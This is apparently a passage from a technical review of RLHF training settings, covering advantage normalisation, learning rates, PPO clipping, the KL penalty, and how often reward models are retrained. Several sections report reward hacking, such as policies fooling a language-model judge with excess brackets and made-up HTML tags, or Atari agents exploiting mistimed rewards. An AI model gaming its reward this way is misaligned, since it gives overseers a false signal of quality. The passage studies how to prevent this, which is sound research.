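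If answers are graded only as pass or fail, the division also changes how much each prompt counts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that for large groups GRPO weights an improvement on a prompt by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the policy's success rate. The weight is 2 when p is 50% but about 10 when p is 1% or 99%, so very hard and very easy prompts count about five times as much as those in the middle.

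Experiments disagree about how much harm this does:

- Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on maths problems. On easy problems, where nearly all the rewards were the same, dividing by the standard deviation destabilised training. On hard problems it made little difference. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation worked better than using the group's own.
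- *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. Dividing by the standard deviation cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 85% to 60%, but a 3-billion-parameter model scored 86% with it and 84% without.
- *Magistral* (2025), the technical report on Mistral's reasoning model, compared normalising by minibatch, by group and not at all, and found no significant difference.
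- *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) found that removing normalisation for each prompt made results consistently worse, though it was testing a different training method.

The first three mostly concern answers that a program can check, so they are only indirect evidence about rewards learned from people. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* comes closer, because a language model graded the answers in its experiment. Without division by the group's standard deviation, the reward improved faster and reached a higher peak. But that version also multiplied the advantages by 6, which makes them larger than GRPO's whenever the standard deviation is above 0.17. The faster improvement could therefore come partly from a larger reward scale.

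Comparisons that remove the division without replacing it have the reverse problem. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that this can shrink the advantages nearly threefold with 8 answers per group, and up to tenfold with 64 to 128. If β stays the same, the KL penalty becomes stronger relative to the reward by the same factor. A fair test of the division would retune β for each version.

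Normalisation does not remove the need for tuning. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) tested PPO on five simulated robot tasks with 625 combinations of settings and 200 runs of each. All three forms of advantage normalisation raised the best scores, but they also widened the gap in score between tuning the settings for each task and using the best single combination for all of them. This happened even though one argument for normalising advantages is that a single entropy weight should then suit many tasks. The tasks had fixed true rewards, so the experiment does not measure the benefit of correcting a learned reward whose scale drifts during training.

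## How much depends on the policy's learning rate, and on what is tuned with it?

Normalising the reward fixes the size of the policy's training signal. How far the policy moves in response depends mainly on the learning rate, the number of updates and β.

A setting can matter because a bad value ruins the run, or because the best value changes from one task to the next. If one value works on every task, researchers can search for it once and everyone can copy it, but otherwise each new task needs its own search, and a value copied from a paper can fail.

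### Measuring how much tuning an algorithm needs

Adkins and colleagues designed two metrics for how much an algorithm relies on fresh tuning. Scores on different tasks have different units, so they first rescale them. On each task, 0 is the 5th percentile of all the scores they recorded and 1 is the 95th. Hyperparameter sensitivity is then

sensitivity = (average score with settings tuned for each task) − (average score of the best single combination)

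Suppose combination A scores 1.0 on one task and 0.2 on another, while combination B scores 0.6 and 0.7. Tuning separately for each task gives 1.0 and 0.7, an average of 0.85. The best single combination is B, which averages 0.65. The sensitivity is the difference between these averages, 0.20.

The other metric, effective hyperparameter dimensionality, is the smallest number of settings one must change between tasks, starting from the best single combination, to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. Adkins and colleagues count 24 hyperparameters in PPO, but tuning is fairly easy for a user who only needs to retune two of them.

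Their experiment varied four settings:

- the policy's learning rate
- the learning rate of the value network, which predicts future reward and helps PPO to calculate advantages
- the weight of the entropy bonus
- λ, which sets how much the advantages rely on rewards the policy has actually received rather than on the value network's predictions

The drawback of normalising advantages, described in the previous section, varied by method. Standardising the advantages in each minibatch raised the score more than it raised the sensitivity. Two methods that divide by a range of percentiles raised the sensitivity more than the score, and one of them also increased the number of settings that needed tuning. A researcher who tunes such a method for every task will report an improvement that someone using fixed settings may not get.

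For plain PPO, Adkins and colleagues found that λ, not the policy's learning rate, was the most useful single setting to retune. The best pair was λ and the entropy weight, and the best three added the value network's learning rate. The grid of policy learning rates ran from 0.00001 to 0.1, but the combinations that the paper lists for plain PPO use 0.0001 on four tasks and 0.00001 on the fifth. One value suited nearly every task, so retuning it gained little. The metrics measure whether a good value carries over between tasks, not how much damage a bad one does. Adkins and colleagues also left out combinations that diverged in more than 10% of runs.

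The study took 4.3 million runs and about 4.5 years of GPU time, with small networks and known true rewards. The language-model sweeps below test two to six values of a setting, often with a single seed.

### What one update does

An answer's advantage is positive if the reward model scores it higher than expected and negative if the score is lower. The training code calculates the gradient of the answer's log probability, which is the direction in parameter space that raises that probability fastest. The update moves the parameters in this direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

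Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the approximate effect of one plain gradient step on one answer, ignoring the rest of the batch:

change in log π(y|x) ≈ η · A · ‖∇ log π(y|x)‖²

Here η is the learning rate, A is the advantage, and the last factor is the squared length of the gradient. If the product is 0.1, the answer becomes about 10% more likely. Doubling the learning rate doubles the change in log probability. Adam rescales the step, so the formula is only a guide to real runs. It also assumes a small step, because the gradient describes the slope at the policy's current parameters, and the slope can be quite different after a large step.

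Writing the answers takes far longer than learning from them. In one maths experiment by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, generating a batch took 7.4 seconds and the update took 0.06 seconds. PPO therefore makes several updates from each batch. After the first, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers, and PPO tracks the difference with a ratio for every token (a word or piece of a word):

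ρ = π(token | prompt and earlier tokens) / π_old(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

where π_old is the policy that wrote the batch. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

With the usual ε of 0.2, the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest end of that range.

| Advantage | Ratio | Objective | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|
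| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Still pushes its probability up |
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | No further push |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.8 | No further push |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | Still pushes its probability down |

The formula takes a minimum so that PPO still applies the full correction when the policy has moved the wrong way, as in the last row, where a bad token has become more likely.

Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability ratio beyond the clip range, but it does not limit how far an update can move the policy. At the first update from each batch, every ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect however large the learning rate is. Ackermann and colleagues make only one update per batch, so clipping never affects their training. Clipping also applies to each token separately. If every token in a 53-token summary reached a ratio of 1.2, the whole summary would be about 16,000 times as likely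 as before.

For the same reason, a clip range only makes sense for a particular algorithm. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) uses 0.20 below and 0.28 above, which gives probabilities more room to rise than to fall. GSPO, a variant of GRPO, computes one ratio for the whole answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends a range of about 0.0003 for GSPO and warns that using GRPO's 0.2 with it makes training fail immediately with numerical errors.

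### How the settings combine

The number of updates depends on several choices:

updates = batches × epochs per batch × (batch size / minibatch size)

As with the reward model, the learning rate times the number of updates gives a rough ceiling on how far Adam can move a parameter. Ono and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model for 2,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.000001, so the ceiling is about 0.002. If they had split each batch into four minibatches and gone through it four times, the same answers would have produced 16 times as many updates and raised the ceiling to 0.032, although clipping would have prevented some of that movement.

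Batch size has two opposing effects on how far the policy moves at a given learning rate. For a fixed number of answers, doubling both the batch and the minibatch halves the number of updates, but each update averages over more answers, so successive steps cancel out less. A published learning rate is therefore incomplete without the batch size and the number of updates.

*Reinforced Graph of Thoughts* (2026) gives a small example of these interactions, though its task is very different from learning human preferences. It uses PPO to train an agent that plans how to prompt a language model. Of 5, 8 and 10 epochs per batch, 8 worked best, and 10 made training unstable on some tasks. Doubling the length of training caused collapse on several tasks. The learning rate falls on a schedule tied to the length of the run, and the paper suggests that it may have stayed high for too long.

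### When the learning rate is too small

If the learning rate is too small, the reward curve stays nearly flat, as it would if the method didn't work. Suppose that at a suitable rate, 500 updates raise the probability of a good answer from 1% to 20%, an increase of 3.0 in its log probability. At a tenth of that rate, the same number of updates raises the log probability by about 0.3, which brings the probability to only 1.35%. A researcher who stops there could easily blame the reward model instead of the learning rate.

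The KL divergence from the reference model helps tell these cases apart. If it is still close to zero, the policy has hardly moved, so the run does not test the reward. But a small divergence could have other causes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), another practical handbook, warns that too narrow a clip range prevents learning and that too large a β leaves the policy stuck at the supervised model.

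Fixing one learning rate for every method can also make a good method look bad. Ackermann and colleagues compared the KL penalty with their own method, gradient regularisation, which penalises large gradients so that the policy settles where small changes to its parameters hardly affect the reward. Of the three learning rates they tried, 0.000003 was best with the KL penalty and 0.000005 was best with gradient regularisation, so using 0.000003 for both would have understated how well their method works. Since 0.000005 was the highest rate they tried, gradient regularisation might have done even better at a higher one.

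Different models also learn at different speeds at the same learning rate. Ono and colleagues used a rate of 0.000001 for both their Pythia and Qwen2.5 policies, but gave the Pythia policies 2,000 updates and the Qwen2.5 policies only 500, because the learned reward levelled off sooner with Qwen2.5.

### When the learning rate is too large

Too high a learning rate can make the policy settle too early on a narrow range of answers, which leaves few alternatives to compare during training. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) compared a higher and a lower rate for PPO on reasoning tasks, scored by accuracy rather than human preference. With the higher rate, accuracy rose sooner but then fluctuated more, and the policy's entropy fell faster.

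The learning rate at which training collapses varies between setups. *What Broke & Why* recommends rates of 0.0000005 to 0.000001 for GRPO with a 14-billion-parameter model, and warns that 0.00001 collapses small models, with entropy failing by step 30. But *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO at 0.00001 over 1,000 updates. A rate of 0.000005 did better than 0.00001 on two of three maths measures and worse on the third. The reward was a programmatic check of the answer, so the policy couldn't raise it by fooling a reward model.

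With a learned reward, a high rate can also bring on over-optimisation sooner, even while the training curve looks perfectly healthy.

### Over-optimisation and distance moved

Ono and colleagues measured this on the Reddit summarising task TL;DR. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to label about 116,000 comparisons, trained a Pythia 1B reward model on them, and then trained a Pythia 1B policy on the learned reward with Dr. GRPO. They used the gold model again to measure how often the policy's summary beat a human-written one.

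The supervised model won 15.7% of the time. Averaged over three seeds, the win rate rose to a peak of 55.8% during training, then fell to 21.0% by the end, while the learned reward kept rising. True reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100. As the policy moved further, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers dropped towards chance (50%). One late summary consisted of fragments separated by slashes, such as "feelings for girl/ situation changed".

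These figures are for the best β the team found, so a careless setting alone doesn't explain the fall. The fall also doesn't seem specific to the gold model, since a judge from an unrelated model family gave the final policy a win rate of only 13.3%.

A small made-up example shows why true reward first rises and then falls. Suppose nearly half of the reference model's answers are dull, with a learned and a true reward of 0, and nearly half are good, with both rewards at 1. One answer in a thousand exploits a mistake in the reward model and has a learned reward of 3 but a true reward of −5. The formula from the previous section gives the best policy for each β:

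| β | KL divergence | Share of exploiting answers | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 1% | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 9% | 1.07 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 5.57 | 85% | 2.71 | −4.13 |

At first the policy mostly replaces dull answers with good ones, so both rewards rise. Answers that exploit the reward model grow faster in proportion, but they are so rare at the start that they don't matter until later. With a low β, the optimal policy is very different from the starting one, and the learning rate and number of updates determine how close the policy gets to it. Stopping early can therefore have much the same effect as a stronger penalty.

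Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a general version. If r is the learned reward and r* the true one, the best policy's gain in true reward is

gain = Cov( r*, exp(r/β) / E[exp(r/β)] )

where the covariance and the average E are over the reference model's answers. When β is large, this is roughly Cov(r*, r)/β. The policy then improves as long as the two rewards broadly agree across ordinary answers. When β is small, the exponential gives almost all the weight to the highest-scoring answers, so the gain depends on whether those few answers are really good. The paper also shows that the loss from using a learned reward instead of the true one grows with the reward model's error and as β shrinks.

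Two policies at the same KL divergence from the reference model can differ a lot in quality. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest reward possible at each KL divergence and found that PPO and GRPO both fell well short of it, while sampling several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one came close.

The quality of the reward model also affects how far the policy can safely be optimized. When Ono and colleagues trained the Pythia reward model on about five times as many comparisons and retuned β, the final win rate with Dr. GRPO rose from 21.0% to 63.3%.

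### What the sweeps found

Ackermann and colleagues ran the most informative learning-rate and β sweeps with a learned reward. They used AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, and had GPT-4.1 Nano supply the comparisons and judge the results. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. For each model, they searched for the best β and used the win rate on training prompts for early stopping.

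| Policy size | Supervised model | Reinforcement learning, β = 0 | Reinforcement learning, best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

All three models improved from reinforcement learning with the best β, but without a penalty the two smaller ones gained almost nothing. The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. When the team repeated the whole pipeline for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from supervised training onwards, the win rate with a tuned penalty ranged from 25.1% to 38.5%, a spread more than twice the 5.9 points that the penalty added.

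They also plot a sweep of the learning rate for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, holding β at 0.1. This finds the best rate for that β, but it can't show whether a weaker penalty would work better with a lower rate. That seems likely, since a lower rate also limits how far the policy moves. *What Broke & Why* advises changing one setting per run, which is sensible for finding the cause of a failure but misses combinations in which two settings have to change together.

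The best β can change a lot between models. On TL;DR, Ono and colleagues tried β values of 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2. They chose 0.01 for Pythia 1B and 0.1 for Qwen2.5 1.5B, although the task, the gold reward model and the learning rate were the same. Part of the difference may come from the two learned rewards having different scales, since doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β.

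Results can differ even with the same model. Ackermann and colleagues also trained Pythia 1B on TL;DR, with Dr. GRPO and the same gold reward model, and reached a win rate of 62.2%, compared with 21.0% at the end of Ono and colleagues' runs. They searched for β between 0.03 and 0.08, whereas the other grid had no values between 0.01 and 0.1. They also trained their reward model on 278,496 comparisons rather than about 116,000, and sampled answers at a lower temperature. The extra reward model data probably accounts for much of the difference, but measuring how much would require changing one thing at a time. The two papers share several authors, so unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely explanation.

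β also means something different if the reference model changes during training. Ackermann and colleagues tested reference resets, which replace the reference model with a copy of the current policy every few hundred updates. If training reached the best policy before every reset, k rounds at a given β would lead to the same policy as one long run at β/k. Five rounds at 0.3 should therefore match a fixed 0.06. In practice, the learned reward was about the same at that point, but the true reward was much higher with resets. With β tuned for each method, resets raised Pythia 1B's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. Gradually lowering β against a fixed reference model helped, but less. The route to a given target therefore matters too, and β describes only the target.

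### Rewards that a program can check

Many recent systems for maths and coding drop the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tested whether this also works with other kinds of reward. They trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and judged correctness with either a programmatic check or a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that was given the right answer. They set β to 0 or 0.05 without tuning it.

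| Reward | Policy size | Test accuracy, β = 0 | Test accuracy, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmatic check | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Programmatic check | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With a programmatic check, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the judge and no penalty, the larger model's accuracy fell far below its starting value of 37.5%. Policies fooled the judge by writing excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags. Policies can exploit a learned reward model in the same way, so settings from work with programmatic rewards are a poor starting point for β.

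Most results on clipping also come from experiments with programmatic rewards. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* widened GRPO's clip range from 0.2 to 0.4 at a learning rate of 0.00001. Gradient spikes grew larger and training accuracy dropped temporarily, so the paper kept 0.2.

### Which policy settings matter most?

No study has varied all of these settings together on a language model with a learned reward, so the order below is a judgement. Measurements with learned rewards count most, followed by other measurements and then practitioners' advice.

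| Rank | Setting | Measured with a learned reward | Measured with other rewards or tasks | Practitioners' advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number of updates | Win rate of 55.8% at the best point, 21.0% at the end | Doubling it caused collapse on several prompting tasks | None cited |
| 2 | β | Best value added 4 to 9 points over no penalty | Cost up to 8 points with a programmatic check, prevented collapse with a judge | 0.01 to 0.1, or at least 0.001 |
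| 3 | Learning rate | Best value was 0.000003 or 0.000005, depending on the method | 0.000005 and 0.00001 both trained a small model | 0.000001 to 0.000005, and lower for a 14-billion model |
| 4 | Clip range | None cited | 0.4 was less stable than 0.2 | 0.2 for PPO, far smaller for GSPO |
| 5 | Epochs per batch | None cited | 8 beat 5 and 10 for a prompting agent | About 4 |
| 6 | Batch size | None cited | None cited | 64 to 256 |
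| 7 | Answers per prompt | Win rates of 21% to 26% with 4, 8 or 16 answers | None cited | Limited mainly by memory |

The advice comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* and *What Broke & Why*, and both sometimes disagree with the experiments. *What Broke & Why* gives 0.001 as the minimum β, but Ono and colleagues' policy collapsed at that value. It also ranks the learning-rate schedule and the clip range as the most sensitive settings, which would put the learning rate above β. That ranking may well be right for programmatic rewards, where β often has little effect.

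The learning rate ranks third here partly because good values seem to carry over between tasks. Most of the language-model experiments with learned rewards use rates between 0.000001 and 0.000005, and one rate suited four of Adkins and colleagues' five robot tasks. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since research groups often start from each other's code and defaults. A rate ten times too high or too low can still ruin a run, but someone starting on a new task can reasonably copy a published rate and use most of the tuning budget on β and deciding when to stop.

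λ and the entropy weight were the most useful settings to retune on the robot tasks, but they don't fit easily into this table. GRPO has no value network and therefore no λ, and the effect of the entropy bonus depends on how much exploration the task needs.

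## How often must the reward model be updated as the policy changes?

Settings such as β limit how far the policy can move from a fixed reward model's training data. The 2017 system instead kept training the reward model as the policy changed.

When the reward model is updated during policy training, each network's training depends on the other's. As the policy learns, it reaches situations that the reward model has never seen, where the model's predictions are less reliable. Retraining the reward model on new comparisons fixes some of these errors, but it also changes the scores that the policy is trained to maximize, so what the policy learned from the old scores may be out of date.

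Ibarz and colleagues' policy learned from a stored record of its last million steps, which covered ten rounds of reward-model training. Stored rewards would have come from about ten different reward models, so the team left them out of the record and recalculated them with the current reward model each time they used a step.

Christiano and colleagues chose training algorithms they expected to work well with a changing reward. The only policy setting they adjusted was the entropy bonus on the robot tasks, because a policy that has settled into one behaviour may not try the alternatives that a new reward favours. They weighted the bonus at 0.01 on every robot task except Swimmer, where they used 0.001.

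### The settings that control the loop

Training the two networks together adds several settings, and each can cause problems in either direction.

| Setting | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Policy steps between reward-model updates | The target changes before the policy has adapted to it | The policy has time to find and exploit errors in the reward |
| New comparisons per round | The reward model learns little about the latest behaviour | The labelling budget runs out early in training |
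| Share of comparisons collected at the start | The policy may learn bad habits from a barely trained reward model | Few comparisons remain for behaviour that appears later |
| Old comparisons kept | The reward model becomes less accurate on early behaviour | New comparisons have little influence |

Both Atari systems collected comparisons quickly at first and then more slowly. After T steps of training, the rate was roughly proportional to

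5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)

so it halved after 5 million steps. Ibarz and colleagues spread 6,300 comparisons over 50 million steps in this way, after an initial 500. That works out at about 53 comparisons in the first round of 100,000 steps and 5 in the last, with half of them arriving in the first 12 million steps. On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues replaced the 5 million in the formula with 2 million and collected a quarter of the comparisons before training began.

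The early comparisons give the policy a usable reward from the start, and the later ones cover new situations as the policy reaches them. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) adds that slowing down gives the policy more time to adapt after each update. These arguments are sensible, but there is little evidence for this particular schedule. Ibarz and colleagues cut the number of comparisons by factors of two, four and six but kept the shape of the schedule the same, and neither Atari paper tests a constant rate.

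People also can't follow a schedule as closely as a program can. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, the synthetic labeller answered after every round, but human annotators answered about every six hours, or once in 12 rounds. Christiano and colleagues' contractors worked at uneven rates, which may have concentrated their comparisons on a narrow range of behaviour. Progress on Hopper, the one-legged robot, was irregular because one contractor departed from the schedule. Some of the gap between human and synthetic results could therefore come from the timing of the answers rather than their quality.

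The two Atari systems also treated old comparisons differently. Ibarz and colleagues kept them all, whereas Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 so that new comparisons would have enough influence. By the end of a run with 5,500 comparisons, their reward model was no longer training on the first 2,500, which included the initial 500.

### What happens when the comparisons stop

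One of the 2017 ablations collected all its comparisons at the beginning of training. The reward model had nearly as many comparisons as usual (5,000 instead of 5,500 on the Atari games), but all of them showed the behavior of an untrained policy.

The results were poor. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies became extremely long and repeated the same sequence of shots. Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and that maximising this part can produce bizarre behaviour. An untrained Pong player loses far more points than it wins, so the comparisons probably included many examples of missing the ball and few of beating the opponent. The ablation shows that a reward model needs some comparisons from later in training, but not how often it needs them.

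Ibarz and colleagues tested a more favourable case. For each of nine games, they froze the finished reward model from the most successful run and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The reward model had already learned from all of that run's comparisons, including comparisons of good play, so one might expect the new policy to learn faster than the original.

The new policy did not do significantly better than policies trained alongside their reward models in any of the games, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed, because the policy had found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly.

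Ibarz and colleagues link these failures to the timing of the learned reward. Their reward models matched the game score closely over stretches of 1,000 steps but less closely over 25, so a model might give a reward slightly before or after the event that earned it. A policy could exploit an early reward by repeating the actions that lead up to the event without ever completing it.

During joint training, such behaviour soon appears in the clips. The annotator marks it down, and the reward model learns to score it lower. Ibarz and colleagues still saw temporary drops in the game score, but found persistent exploitation only when they froze the reward model. Their learning curves for the three failures show one seed per game, so they are better evidence that a frozen model can fail than of how often it does.

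### Reward models that fail to train a new policy

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied these failures in more detail in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They used the true reward to evaluate two kinds of policy. The sampler trains alongside the reward model, while the relearner starts from random parameters and trains on the finished reward model.

McKinney and colleagues found that on HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, training the sampler for longer between rounds of comparisons produced better samplers but worse relearners. Each reward model learned from 2,000 synthetic comparisons in 50 rounds of 40. They varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps (20,000 to 160,000 per round). They did ten runs for each amount and trained five relearners on each finished reward model.

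The clips being compared suggest a reason for this. With 8 million steps, the sampler soon ran well, so most comparisons were between two clips of good running. With 1 million, the clips varied much more in quality. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model in the longer runs overfitted to good running and gave poor guidance to a policy that couldn't yet run. They did not test this by directly changing the mix of comparisons. In a small grid world where the agent had to reach one corner, extra training did not hurt the relearners, although the learned reward drifted further from the true one.

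A second grid world shows how an ensemble can help. A wall with a narrow gap divides its 400 cells into an inside half and an outside half, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The sampler usually stayed inside, so the comparisons contained little about the outside half, and the reward model's predictions there were largely arbitrary.

With a single reward model, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with a true reward near zero. When the rewards from five models were averaged, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same in both cases.

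Averaging works here because the models make different mistakes in cells their training data barely covers. Suppose the correct reward in 200 such cells is 0, and each model's errors are random with a standard deviation of 4. A single model's highest prediction among them will be about 11, which exceeds the true reward of 10 in the best inside cells, so a relearner will head for that cell. If the five models' errors are independent, averaging cuts the standard deviation to 1.8 and the highest error to about 5, so staying inside is still the better choice.

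Real errors are only partly independent. McKinney and colleagues report the ensemble result only for this grid world, and they warn that what helps in small experiments may not help in larger ones.

A good sampler is therefore weak evidence of a good reward model. The sampler learned from a series of reward models, and each one only had to improve the policy from where it was at the time. A relearner has to get from random behaviour to good behaviour using only the last model, and it may pass through situations the sampler never visited.

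Someone who needs only one policy for one environment can keep the sampler and throw the reward model away. A relearning failure matters more to someone who wants to reuse the reward model with a larger policy or a better training algorithm, or to share it with other researchers. McKinney and colleagues recommend testing reward models by training new policies on them, which takes another full training run but no more human comparisons.

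The usual recipe for language models is a milder form of this test. It also trains the policy against a fixed reward model, but the policy starts as the supervised model, whose outputs the reward model scores most accurately.

### Correcting a reward model without new comparisons

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) tried to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes, using only the original comparisons. They assume that a reward model can't match people's preferences perfectly everywhere. Training finds the best fit for the supervised model's answers, but the best fit for the current policy's answers may be different, even with more comparisons from the supervised model.

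Their method retrains the reward model with importance weighting, which gives more weight to comparisons that the current policy would be more likely to produce. For two answers y and y′ to a prompt x, the weight is

w = π(y|x) · π(y′|x) / (π₁(y|x) · π₁(y′|x))

where π is the current policy and π₁ is the supervised model that wrote the answers. If each answer is now 20 times as likely as before, the comparison counts 400 times as much. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on new comparisons of the current policy's answers.

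In practice, these weights vary far too much. If the current policy gave every token in two 53-token summaries just 5% more probability, the weight would already be about 176, and a handful of comparisons could dominate training. Ackermann and colleagues therefore used a much flatter version:

w′ = ( P / (0.9 P₁ + 0.1 P) )^0.001

Here P is the probability of the pair of answers under the current policy, and P₁ is their probability under the supervised model. This weight cannot exceed 1.002. If every token in the two summaries became only a seventh as likely, the weight would still be 0.81. The tested correction is therefore much milder than the theoretical one.

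The main test again used Pythia 1B, the Reddit summarising task and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. Each stage of the method trains the policy on 100,000 answers. Between stages, the method retrains the reward model, makes the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, and resets the value network and the optimiser. The table gives win rates against the dataset's reference summaries.

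| Method | Win rate, single seed | Win rate, three seeds (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.7% | 62.9% ± 2.7 |
| PPO with a new KL reference | 67.5% | Not reported |
| Corrected reward model, 2 stages | 68.6% | 71.4% ± 2.9 |
| Corrected reward model, 3 stages | 71.7% | 73.6% ± 1.7 |
| Corrected reward model, 4 stages | 74.4% | Not reported |
| Corrected reward model, 5 stages | 74.9% | Not reported |

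The rise from 59.7% to between 68.6% and 74.9% was measured with one seed, but the three-seed results support a gain of about 9 to 11 points with two or three stages. The evidence for adding a fourth or fifth stage is weaker. Those runs also trained on more answers than the 300,000 used for PPO in the main comparison.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the corrected reward model. Changing only the KL reference, as in the reference resets in the previous section, raised the win rate by nearly 8 points, about two-thirds of the gain from the full three-stage method. The remaining 4 points could come from the weights, from the fresh start that retraining gives the reward model, or partly from luck. A run that retrained the reward model with equal weights would help separate these explanations. The paper's sweep varies the exponent from 0.001 to 0.03, and every value beat PPO, but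 the sweep doesn't include zero, which would make the weights equal.

Ackermann and colleagues also tested whether PPO just needed a weaker KL penalty. Lowering β helped, but even the best value didn't match their method. With GPT-4.1 Nano as both labeller and judge, three stages raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%. On chatbot instructions, the gain was only about 3 points. Three stages took modestly longer than PPO, at 653 minutes compared with 549.

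### Why more frequent retraining did worse

Ackermann and colleagues found that retraining the reward model less often gave better results, although more frequent retraining should help if the reward model becomes less accurate as the policy changes. They varied k, the number of answers the policy trains on between retrainings, from 10,000 to 100,000. Larger values gave a better final score and a better score at the same KL divergence from the supervised model.

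They suggest that the value network is responsible, because it starts from scratch after each retraining. Its error was high for roughly the first 20,000 answers. With k at 10,000, the policy would learn from unreliable advantage estimates throughout every stage.

This explanation is plausible but untested. A smaller k also moves the KL reference more often, which loosens the limit on how far the policy can drift, and these runs used a single seed. Repeating the sweep with GRPO, which has no value network, would be a good test. A small k had an advantage early in training, so it may suit short runs.

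The definition of k could also mislead anyone reimplementing the method. The paper sometimes describes k as a number of policy updates, but the value of 100,000 refers to training samples. Each batch contains hundreds of answers, so someone who read k as a number of updates would train hundreds of times too long.

### Collecting new comparisons in rounds

Reweighting can't add information about answers that the supervised model never wrote. Getting that information requires comparing the current policy's answers. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied what to carry over between rounds of RLHF. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a gold reward model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, a new reward model trained on the comparisons, and the policy trained for 6,000 PPO steps. Most configurations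 had eight seeds.

Training the reward model on the comparisons from every round worked far better than using only the latest round or a fixed-size sample from all of them. Part of the advantage probably comes from having more data, since by the fourth round the full set is four times as large as either alternative. But the result also fits McKinney and colleagues' results, because the full set keeps comparisons of both early and recent behaviour.

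For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after four in every configuration. Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round was reliable, though it discards what the policy has learned. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. A better reward model may not correct a policy that is already over-optimised and produces little variety.

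### Updating both models continuously

At the other extreme, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026) updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. The Google DeepMind paper compares this with two slower schedules, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a larger reward model in place of human labellers. The offline version collects all its comparisons from the starting policy. The periodic version collects 25,600 at a time, then retrains both the reward model and the policy from their starting points on everything collected so far. Shorter periods give better results but require more full rounds of training.

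Continuous updates avoid the repeated training but have a problem of their own. In earlier online methods, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. A lower learning rate delayed the collapse, and going back to an earlier version of the policy avoided its effects, but both gave worse results than Asghari and colleagues' own solution. They train the policy on the signal

P(y preferred to y′) − ½ + ε

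where P is the reward model's prediction and ε is a small positive number. Without ε, training pushes the better answer up exactly as hard as it pushes the worse one down. Adding ε gives both answers a slight upward push, and this was enough to prevent the collapse without a lower learning rate.

The full system matched offline training on 200,000 comparisons while using fewer than 20,000. This result can't be attributed to frequent updates alone, because the system also estimates its own uncertainty and uses it to choose which answers to compare. The paper projects a thousandfold reduction in the comparisons needed once the system has used 1 million, but this is an extrapolation.

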